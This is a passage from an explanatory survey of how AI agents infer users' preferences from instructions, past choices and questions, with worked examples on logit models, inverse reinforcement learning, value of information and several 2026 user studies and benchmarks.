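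The researchers also had a model remove details of the user's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, and the estimates hardly changed.

| User described to the agent | Assigned willingness to pay | Average estimate | Average estimate without personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student on a very tight budget | $50 | $88 | $91 |
| Recent graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $112 |
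| Young marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $173 |
| Consultant who travels often | $200 | $260 | $241 |
| Music enthusiast with a comfortable career | $300 | $377 | $366 |
| Serious audiophile | $500 | $510 | $486 |

The way each agent shopped revealed what kind of user it had. The student's agent questioned whether a better model was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and didn't object to a $400 price. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, because the agent behaves as the person described would. In another test, they rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, and the slope fell only to 0.85.

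The experiment involved no real buyers, so the near-perfect slope shows only that a model reading the conversation guessed roughly the amount the researchers had in mind for each type of person. An actual graduate student might happily spend $300 on headphones. The guesses also depended on the wording. Three descriptions written for the $300 level led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The researchers also did not remove all the personal details, since at least one edited conversation still included a request for something "reasonably priced".

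Even a rough estimate could be valuable to a seller who can set a different price for each customer. Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak, but they didn't test an agent that had a description but was told to shop as if it had none. Their proposals, such as an anonymizing intermediary between buyer and seller, would make the agent's service less personal. For now, a user can tell the agent less. Someone buying headphones needs to say that they must last through a long flight, but perhaps doesn't need to mention being a consultant who takes one every Monday.

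### What written instructions do best

An agent has no good way to learn some preferences except by being told. If a worker has never done a task involving a webcam, the agent can't tell from that alone whether they hate being filmed or have never come across such a task. One of Rusak and colleagues' participants explained that they had no webcam or microphone set up and preferred their privacy. Another wanted to avoid anything about animals after a task had shown them upsetting images without warning. A ranking of 50 tasks would not reveal this if none of the tasks involved animals.

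Written instructions can also convey goals that nothing in a user's past would suggest. One Project Deal participant told Claude to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. More usefully, someone who decides to save for a house can tell an agent the same day, when their past purchases would still suggest the opposite.

Past choices predicted people's picks slightly better than instructions did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiments, but a user can read an instruction and change it. Before signing a lease, Mara's agent could show her its list: pets required, price most important, then commute and light. She would probably notice that noise was missing. The snowboard's owner had no chance to make such a correction, because Anthropic's agents never checked back with anyone before closing a deal.

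A check like this catches only the errors that the user can recognize.

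## Learning from users' choices

Choices can reveal errors that users wouldn't notice in their own instructions. If Mara writes that she wants a modern apartment but nine of the eleven listings she saves are in old buildings, her agent needs a way to work out from those choices what she values.

### The logit choice model

A choice between two options doesn't show how much better the user liked the one they picked, or whether they picked it by accident. Choice models therefore treat an option's value as the sum of an explained part, which depends on its attributes, and a random part, which covers moods, slips and anything missing from the data. The user picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the logit model:

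probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[v(A) − v(B)]))

Here v(A) and v(B) are the explained parts. If they are equal, the user picks A half the time. If v(A) is greater than v(B) by 1, the user picks A 73% of the time, and if it is greater by 3, 95% of the time.

Early choice models described how people tell stimuli apart and how they choose transport in cities, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes logit as by far the most common choice model in applied work today. Developers also use logit's two-option formula to train language models on people's choices between answers.

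For the traveller who has to choose between flights, the explained part could be

v = −a × fare − b × hours

The ratio b/a is the number of dollars the traveller would pay to save an hour. In this invented example, the agent has two past bookings, assumes a is 0.02, and compares three possible dollar values for an hour. The table shows how likely each booking is under each value.

| Past booking | $5 an hour | $15 an hour | $25 an hour |
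|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $60 more to save 6 hours | .35 | .65 | .86 |
| Refused to pay $100 more to save 5 hours | .82 | .62 | .38 |
| Both | .29 | .40 | .32 |

The agent picks $15, the value that makes the actual bookings most probable. The other two values make them only slightly less probable, so the agent is still quite unsure after two bookings. With more bookings, it could narrow the range and estimate *a* as well.

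Choices can't reveal everything about v, however much data the agent has. *Multiple Choice*, an econometrics text, explains that a person's choices stay the same if every option's value rises by the same amount, or if all the values, including their random parts, double. The agent can therefore estimate only differences in value between options, relative to the size of the random part. A traveller with a = 0.02 and b = 0.3 values an hour at $15, and so does one with a = 0.01 and b = 0.15, but the second chooses less consistently. If a flight saves 24 hours for an extra $170, the first would take it 98% of the time and the second 87%.

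The model assumes that the agent has listed the attributes that matter and knows which options the user considered, and that the user's mistakes are random. If a traveller always forgets to count the journey to a distant airport, the agent will mistake this for a preference for distant airports.

### From single choices to sequences of actions

Many goals show up only over a series of actions. For example, crossing the city to view an apartment makes sense only as a step toward finding a home. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from such sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns behavior that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

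The earliest versions, from 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the person's behavior most clearly beat the alternatives, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most later work assumes instead that

probability of a sequence ∝ exp(total reward of the sequence)

Boltzmann rationality is the logit model with whole sequences of actions as the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several limitations of this model, including that it ignores the limits of human thinking.

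An agent that copies what its user does, without learning a reward function, fails when circumstances change. An agent that has learned only that its user takes the 7:40 train can't help when the line is closed, while one that has learned that the user wants to arrive by nine without changing trains can look for a bus. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a new tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on why investors trade, not just how they trade now.

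### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent learns more from a user's choices or from the user's description of them. They recruited US adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the answers of 267. Each participant first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, which differed in the possible prizes and their probabilities. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing the prompt, and had to spend at least a minute on it. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

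One agent saw a participant's 13 original choices and another saw only the prompt. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The match rate is the share of the participant's 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly. Participants had reason to take each step seriously because their bonus depended on one decision made by them or by one of their agents.

| Information about the participant | Average match rate |
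|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65% of the time, because most people agree about many of the pairs. The prompt added six percentage points to this and the choices added nine. The three-point difference is statistically clear but small, about one extra correct prediction in every 33 choices.

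Predictions based on just two choices were as accurate as those based on the prompt when the choices were between lotteries that were hard to compare, or came from a set designed to reveal quirks in how people treat risk. Predictions based on two easy choices were less accurate, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way. The economic model in the last row, which combines a standard theory of risk-taking with logit errors, did as well as the language model, so the agent had no special advantage in learning from choices on this task.

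The AI-written prompts suggest why participants' own prompts did worse. Claude received the same instructions as the participants and described each person's preferences based on their 13 choices. An agent given this description did about as well as one given the choices, so a written description can contain the relevant information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' prompts, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap arises mostly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Low effort may also contribute, since the participants' prompts averaged only about two sentences and the gap was smaller for more patient participants.

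### Who was easier to predict

Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. The gap depended on how often a person departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, a person departs from the theory if they prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair offers the same prizes at a quarter of the original chances, so someone who followed the theory would prefer the same prize in both pairs. Many people switch, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 with similar examples.

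Participants could show up to four such reversals across the 13 choices. For the quarter who showed none, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest this may be because people who show reversals have more complicated preferences. "I avoid risk" describes some people well, but someone who avoids risk only when a certain prize is available has more to explain.

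Participants could not tell which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly above chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. Those who relied on their prompt believed it worked better, but on average it worked worse.

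The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, although prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than those written by participants. The models differed more when they had both the prompt and the choices. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, which happened in roughly one case in four, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A user who switches models may therefore get different decisions from the same instructions and history. Ellis and Huang link the difference to how the companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation.

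### How far the lottery result extends

Lotteries are a favorable case for learning from choices. A few numbers describe each lottery completely, and participants saw all of those numbers on screen, so they did not need to experience a lottery to know what it was like. The new pairs also closely resembled the old ones. When participants wrote their prompts, they had just made 13 relevant choices and could look at them, an advantage that people writing ordinary instructions lack. A user who describes their taste in apartments before viewing any might do worse.

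The experiment also treats participants' own later choices as correct. This is reasonable for measuring prediction, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should repeat choices the user would regret. An agent that learned to repeat someone's arithmetic mistakes would score better than one that avoided them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when choices and statements diverge, for example because of impatience.

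### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behavior can settle which choices are errors. Suppose Mara keeps picking sporty men. Two explanations fit every choice she makes:

She wants sporty men, and picks whoever suits her best.
She wants to avoid sporty men, and picks whoever suits her worst.

In their notation, R is a person's reward function and p is the "planner", which turns goals into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). If −p is a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then

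(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so flipping both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. Nobody would seriously believe that Mara always picks the worst man, but the reason is what we know about people, not anything in her choices. Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. A man who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and keep failing.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific remedy, doesn't help either. Turning a goal and a planner into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols, so the false explanation is almost as simple as the true one. Other simple explanations, such as that the person has no goals and just follows a fixed routine, are useless for learning what the person wants.

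Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than these useless ones, because it would have to include the exact strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is weaker, because human goals and biases, though complicated, might still be the simplest way to generate human behavior. Similar reasoning would suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. But the argument about opposite goals holds however complicated the true explanation is.

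An agent therefore needs some assumptions about how people make mistakes, and it can't learn them from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share many of them, since people often agree on who is acting irrationally. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than the worst available option, rules out the backwards explanation of Mara's choices.

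### Can an agent learn how its user errs?

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that an agent could infer its user's goals from their behavior if it knew how the user makes mistakes. Mistakes can even help show how strongly a user prefers one option to another. A perfectly consistent traveller would always take the better flight, whether it was better by $2 or $200, so no single choice would show the size of the difference. If a traveller errs more often when two flights are close in value, the agent can use the frequency of errors to estimate how close they are.

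*Human irrationality* (2021) examines several kinds of bias and finds that the way people depart from rationality can carry extra information about their goals, if the observer models those departures correctly. An observer who wrongly assumes people are rational can end up worse off than one who ignores their behavior altogether.

Getting the right model of how people plan is the hard part. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn people's planning methods from data instead of assuming them. This gave better estimates of their goals than a wrong assumption did. But the method had to approximate planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends that an agent learn from data but start from biases that psychologists already know about.

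Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who misjudges how well past choices turned out. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses among restaurants, and a particular restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time. The user recognizes every good meal but remembers half of the bad ones as good. The restaurant then seems good

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

or 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose restaurants really are that good. An agent that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it has.

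An agent may be able to detect a different bias, confirmation bias, by changing the results a user gets. People with this bias discount bad results more when they already expect good ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a long enough run of bad results will usually drive an unbiased user away, while a confident, biased user stays. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on expectations. The proofs also concern idealized users who follow a particular learning rule, and few people would want an agent to deliberately give them a dozen bad dinners to test for bias. It would be more acceptable for an agent to suggest a different restaurant once and ask how it was.

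### The inversion problem

An agent can predict a user's choices well without learning what the user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks milk and finds new foods the owner enjoys. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by buying only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat more, so it gradually replaces these with large bags, and the owner eats more Doritos than they want to.

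Working backwards from users' behavior to their unmeasured mental states has been called an inversion problem and compared to sonar. A submarine's crew can convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance only because they know how sound travels through water. Similarly, to infer what users want from what they choose, an agent needs a theory of how users' wants lead to their choices. More data will improve the agent's predictions of behavior but won't supply that theory.

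For example, an audit of Facebook found that its news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers controlled for how interesting users found the content. Yet when users answered deliberately, they valued the two groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since people scroll through posts almost automatically but think before adding a friend. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

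Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing behaviors that take different amounts of thought. On a news site, clicking a headline is nearly automatic, while reading to the end is more deliberate. If users often click on articles but don't finish them, the agent has reason to doubt that clicks reflect what they want. The agent could also ask a small number of users what they were glad to have seen, and apply the pattern to similar users. Neither method fully solves the problem, because deliberate choices and survey answers can also be mistaken. Kleinberg and colleagues say that there are no general techniques yet for inferring what users want from their behavior, but that a partial correction can still help. Search engines, for example, improved once their designers accounted for people's habit of clicking on the top results regardless of quality.

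### What a dating record leaves out

In dating, behavior is an especially poor guide to what people want. Mara's likes reflect only her reactions to photographs and a few lines of text, and an agent that copied them would have missed Tom. Ratings after dates are better evidence, but the agent can collect far fewer of them.

The record of her dates has a further problem, because other people helped to create it:

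number of dates = profiles shown × share she likes × share who agree to meet

Suppose an app shows Mara many more musicians than runners, and the runners are harder to get a date with.

| | Musicians | Runners |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles shown | 200 | 40 |
| Profiles Mara likes | 40 (20%) | 16 (40%) |
| Men who agree to meet her | 10 (25%) | 2 (12.5%) |

To learn from Mara's choices on a dating app, an agent needs a record of every profile she saw, including those she passed over. She likes runners' profiles twice as often as musicians' when she sees them. But she sees far more musicians, so she has liked more of them in total, and she has dated five for every runner. An agent that counted only her likes or her dates would conclude that she prefers musicians. Even the full record may not be enough if she skips men she expects to turn her down.

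If the app has never shown Mara a man over 45, her record contains no evidence about whether she would like one. An agent that treats the absence of such men as her preference is wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this error in robots that learn from people's choices. Some versions of the error made the robot's later decisions much worse, while others did no harm on average. The paper suggests that a robot could look for choices that make little sense given the options it has assumed, and check those options with the person. A dating agent could do the same, but it would have to show Mara some older men to learn how she reacts to them.

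### When the agent made the choice

As agents take over more decisions, fewer of the choices in a user's history will be the user's own. Suppose Mara's agent guesses that she likes sporty men and books her three dates with runners. If it later counts those bookings as evidence of her taste, it will become more confident without learning anything, because it picked the runners using its estimate, û, and would have booked them whatever Mara wanted. The smart pantry has a milder version of this problem. Its owner does eat the Doritos, but only because the pantry keeps buying them.

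A company that sells to agents can draw similar false conclusions. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the hotel is best for both. The bookings are correct, but they don't show whether the hotel should invest in soundproofing or transport. Suppose, with numbers adapted from Gupta, that soundproofing is worth 0.5 more than transport to each customer who wants quiet and 0.3 less to each who wants to be near the meeting. If both kinds of customer are equally likely to book the hotel, the bookings don't reveal the share of each kind. The average advantage of soundproofing could then be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.5, and more bookings would not narrow the range.

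Gupta tested how much an analyst could learn from agents' choices in 4,800 requests to two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. In each request, the model received invented preferences and chose one of four options. Mini picked the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%. Gupta then tried to calculate from these choices which of two product improvements would benefit customers more. In all 36 comparisons, the choices were consistent with either improvement being better. Choices from a program that always picked the best option also failed to show which was better, so better agents alone would not have solved the problem.

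In a follow-up, Gupta asked the models to report which preference mattered most to the customer. Their reports settled three of nine comparisons, while their choices on the same tasks settled none. A simple program that read the preferences directly from the input settled seven. The customers were imaginary, and because the method was conservative, some comparisons may have remained unsettled only for lack of data. Still, the follow-up shows how much information is lost when a system keeps an agent's decisions but discards the instructions behind them.

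Users who compare an agent's choices with their own can also be misled about whether it shares their preferences. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) examine agents that may misread the set of options. For example, an agent asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might interpret "economics" too broadly and recommend a paper from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas prove that such an agent's recommendations may match the user's preferences every time even though it ranks the options differently. The difference might show only when the agent reads a new set of options correctly.

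Gupta proposes that agents keep a "decision receipt" that would record separately what the agent did, what the user told it, what the agent inferred, and what the user later confirmed. Mara's receipt for the three dates with runners would list the bookings as the agent's actions and the idea that she likes sporty men as its guess. If she cancelled one date and asked to see another of the men again, the receipt would list both as her own actions.

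## Learning by asking questions during the task

Past choices often fit several explanations, and a question can sometimes settle which is right. The traveller's two past bookings did not show whether an hour of travel time was worth $5, $15 or $25 to them. The agent could buy a ticket on its best guess or ask first. It already has the list of flights on sale, so before taking up the traveller's time, it can work out whether an answer would change which ticket it buys.

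### Deciding whether to ask

Putting a value on information is an old idea in decision theory, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a loop that a language model can run:

1. The agent lists several hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each one a probability.
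2. It drafts a few questions. For each, it considers the possible replies, how each reply would change the probabilities, and which option it would then choose.
3. It asks the question that should improve its choice the most, updates the probabilities and starts again.
4. It stops and acts once no question is worth the trouble of answering.

Let b be the agent's current probabilities, and let u(x, θ) be the value of option x if hypothesis θ is true. If the agent acts without asking, the best it can expect is

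V(b) = max over x of Σ b(θ) × u(x, θ)

Suppose the user gives reply y to question q, and the probabilities become b_y. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer first:

VOI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum is over the possible replies y, and p(y) is the probability the agent gives to each. The agent asks only if VOI(q) exceeds c, the burden on the user of answering.

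In the flight case, the faster ticket costs $170 more and saves 24 hours. If the agent thought the three hourly values were equally likely before seeing the bookings, it now gives $5 a probability of about 29%. At $5 an hour the slower flight is better by $50, and at either higher value the faster one is better. Without asking, the agent should buy the faster ticket. A reliable answer would change that choice only if the true value is $5, in which case switching would gain the user $50, so the question is worth 0.29 × $50, or about $14.

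Now suppose the two flights differ by only $17 and 2.4 hours. The agent is as unsure as before, but the question is worth only about $1.40. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below some threshold would treat the two cases alike. Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that used such thresholds and agents that asked a fixed number of questions, in tasks that included choosing flights and shopping online. Their method did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. These were benchmark tests, not trials with real users. The method relies on the language model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions.

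The formula also rules out questions that reveal a lot about the user but nothing about the decision. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers, picks each question for what it should reveal about the answers VISTA has to predict, rather than for how much it reduces uncertainty in general. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) similarly aims to find the user's best option without measuring every preference equally well.

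### When an answer is worth nothing

The value of a question also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the agent is 60% sure that the user prefers A to B. If it acts now, it picks A, with an expected value of 0.6. A perfectly reliable answer would raise that to 1, so the question is worth 0.4.

If the user's answer is right only 60% of the time, asking the question doesn't improve the agent's choice. The user will say "A" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the agent will pick A with more confidence. The user will say "B" with probability 0.48, and the agent's confidence in A will fall from 60% to 50%, which isn't low enough to favor B. Neither reply gives the agent a reason to switch, so the expected value stays at 0.6.

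In this example, an answer that is right with probability r, where r is at least 0.6, is worth r − 0.6, so an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2. If the burden of answering offsets 0.05 of that value, the agent should ask only if it expects the answer to be right more than 65% of the time.

Two weak answers can be useful together. If the agent asks two different questions, each with a 60% chance of a right answer and with independent errors, two replies of "B" would justify switching. The pair is worth 0.048, although the first question alone is worth nothing. An agent that looks only one question ahead, like Dong and colleagues' agent, would stop too early. But asking the same question twice rarely gives independent errors, because a sincerely mistaken user will probably repeat the mistake.

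This is why many questions about what people want in a partner have little value. In the 43-country study, a typical trait made people like someone more even if they rated the trait as less desirable than most people did. So if two men differ only in that trait, the agent should suggest the one with more of it, whatever Mara answers. Her answer matters only if the men also differ in other ways that nearly offset the difference in the trait.

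An answer can be more useful for one decision than for another. What Mara says about sporty men may help an agent predict which invitations she would accept, even if it is little help in predicting whom she would enjoy meeting.

### Traits, options and past experiences

An agent can ask about a trait in general ("Do you like sporty men?"), about two concrete options ("Would you rather meet Tom or Ben?"), or about a past experience ("When did you last enjoy an evening with someone new?").

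*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the types of questions a language model can ask users. In the study of 388 people, GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or showed examples to judge. Other participants wrote a prompt or labelled ready-made examples instead. The model then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written prompts on all three topics, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and people found answering them less demanding than writing a prompt. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one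 ending in ".edu".

Later work trains models to ask better questions instead of just prompting them to. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a full user profile, removes the answers one at a time, and teaches the model to ask the questions that would restore them.

When users choose between concrete options, they don't have to generalize about their preferences. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, two difficult choices predicted later ones as well as a written prompt did. But the agent has to pick the options carefully. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) points out that near-ties are the hardest choices for people to make, but an observer needs them to locate a person's preferences exactly. In user studies with 27 people, *Asking Easy Questions* (2019)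 found that questions chosen for how much information they were expected to provide were easier to answer than those from an older method, which often offered options that people couldn't tell apart. The best pair is one where the user can choose easily and the agent is unsure which option they will pick.

Pointing out the difference between the options can also help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn from a person's demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot detects which aspects of the task the teacher neglected, shows two movements that differ in those aspects, and asks the teacher to focus on that difference. In a user study, choosing questions this way improved what the robot learned, and so did explaining them. Mara's agent could show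 her two similar apartments, one on a busy road, and mention the traffic. Her answer would show that she prefers quiet, but perhaps not how much rent she would pay for it, because the agent had drawn her attention to the noise.

Questions about past experience elicit things that actually happened, but those experiences have to resemble the decision to help predict it. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer asked for concrete stories about topics such as their values and how they coped with problems. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always predicting the most common answer scored 40.7%.

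Su and colleagues had another model look for the cause of the wrong predictions. For 85% of those it checked, it found nothing in the interview that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their general character, which rarely settled a particular dilemma. The researchers recommend asking about past behavior and about short scenarios that resemble the target decision. But when they tested four fixed questions along these lines, such as one about a time the person broke a rule, accuracy did not improve. The study is small, and moral dilemmas may be harder to predict than tastes in apartments.

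Evidence on partner preferences favors asking about particular people the user has met when the goal is to predict whom the user will like. General ideals hardly predict liking for a new person, but Baxter and colleagues found that what people reported after a four-minute date helped predict later contact and interest. Choices between two profiles are probably best for predicting whom the user will agree to meet.

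This support is indirect, because no partner study seems to have asked the same people all three kinds of question and compared the predictions. Baxter and colleagues also predicted later interest in the same person. So Mara's account of her date with Tom may help an agent decide whether to arrange a second date with him, but it may not show which stranger she would like next.

### Users who don't have an answer yet

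Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* that users may not have answers to questions like these. Someone buying their first hiking boots, for example, may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say how much they want.

The researchers borrow a distinction from economics. Buyers can immediately state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price. They first need to see examples for an "experience" feature, or get an explanation for a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. When Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference, so some may have been guesses.

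Their benchmark, CoShop, tests whether agents can help such users. It has 300 simulated users, each based on a real customer of the clothing company H&M or a real user of the film site MovieLens or the book site Goodreads. The target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The person's history determines what the simulated user understands. If a customer bought black clothes far more often than expected from the catalog, the simulated customer can state a color preference when asked. The simulated customer needs examples to understand features that the real customer chose about as often as chance would predict, and explanations to understand features that are rare or that the real customer tended to avoid.

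A language model plays the user and knows only the preferences the user has formed so far, which average between two and four at the start. The agent can add a preference by showing an item and describing one of its experience features, but asking about such a feature achieves nothing. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user picks one based on the preferences formed by then, and the agent succeeds only if the user picks the target.

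| | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five models | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| Users who picked the target | 56% | 46% | 20% |
| Share of their preferences that users had formed by the end | 46% | 40% | 38% |

No model scored above 56% in any category. Poor searching was not the main reason, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94% when it received every preference in advance, but 28% when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57% with users who could answer any question and 28% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features.

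Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents taught users too little. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. They often described an example by repeating what the user had requested. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

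Users who had learned little also had trouble recognizing the right item. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65% of clothing users, but only 56% picked it. Some of the agents' reports left out or misstated features that would have helped.

The 56% figure doesn't measure how many real shoppers would be satisfied, because the agent had to find one exact item among 37,570, and a customer might have been just as happy with a similar sweater. The benchmark's rules also ensure that some preferences stay unformed if the agent explains nothing. Newer models than the five tested may do better. The most important limitation is that each simulated user has a correct item from the start, so learning can only bring the user closer to it. A real salesperson's explanation can lead someone to buy the wrong boots, and CoShop can't detect this kind of error.

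*AcCoRD* (2026), a similar simulation for testing shopping and travel agents, includes preferences that appear only if the agent raises the subject. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained models to help people work out what they want from a piece of writing or a drawing. Someone who asks for a "unique tone" may not be able to describe it, but can tell that one draft is too emotional and another too distant. In simulations, one model responded to an instruction to help users explore by asking questions they couldn't answer, and its results got worse. Another responded by offering options, and its results improved.

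Kim and colleagues also tested a trained model with 75 people who each had to write a story, poem or essay. Of those who used it, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model instructed to help users explore. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Users of the trained model also tended to finish faster. Some wrote that it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

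### What questions do to the user

Every question takes the user's time and patience, and each additional one is probably more annoying. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that a user may have several tasks under way, so a question about one task takes attention that another may need. The agent can search for the missing information itself before asking, or continue with other work while it waits for a reply.

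The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to compare two paths, using wordings meant to pull their answers in different directions. One question was which path "reflects better decision-making", and another was which "has better immediate outcomes". A user comparing two jobs could likewise answer differently depending on whether the agent asks which is the wiser choice or which they would enjoy more next month.

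The answers an agent allows also affect what it learns. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people expressed indifference more often when they ranked a list that allowed ties than when they compared options in pairs. When a list did not allow ties, they more often left their preferences incomplete. An agent that forces a choice may therefore record a preference where the user has none. The order of the options can have the same effect, as it did for the shoppers who favored the right-most stockings.

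An assistant's questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment in Chicago. For half of them, an AI assistant asked two questions before recommending an option. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

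| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations took account of people's answers. But people also accepted more of the flawed ones. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. A question about installation may have led them to assume that the assistant had dealt with installation properly. The purchases were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. Still, an agent that asks questions should also show how its choice meets each requirement, including those it didn't ask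 about.

### Informing or steering

An agent that helps users form preferences can also influence which ones they form. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant has more influence over what users end up wanting when they start with no direction.

Suppose Mara has no opinion about balconies. Her agent asks whether she would like one and shows her four attractive apartments, all with balconies. She says she would love one, so the agent records this as her preference and uses it to justify a higher rent. She may have liked the high ceilings instead. People in the Reditry studies made a similar mistake when they attributed some of the appeal of a set of faces to the invented trait.

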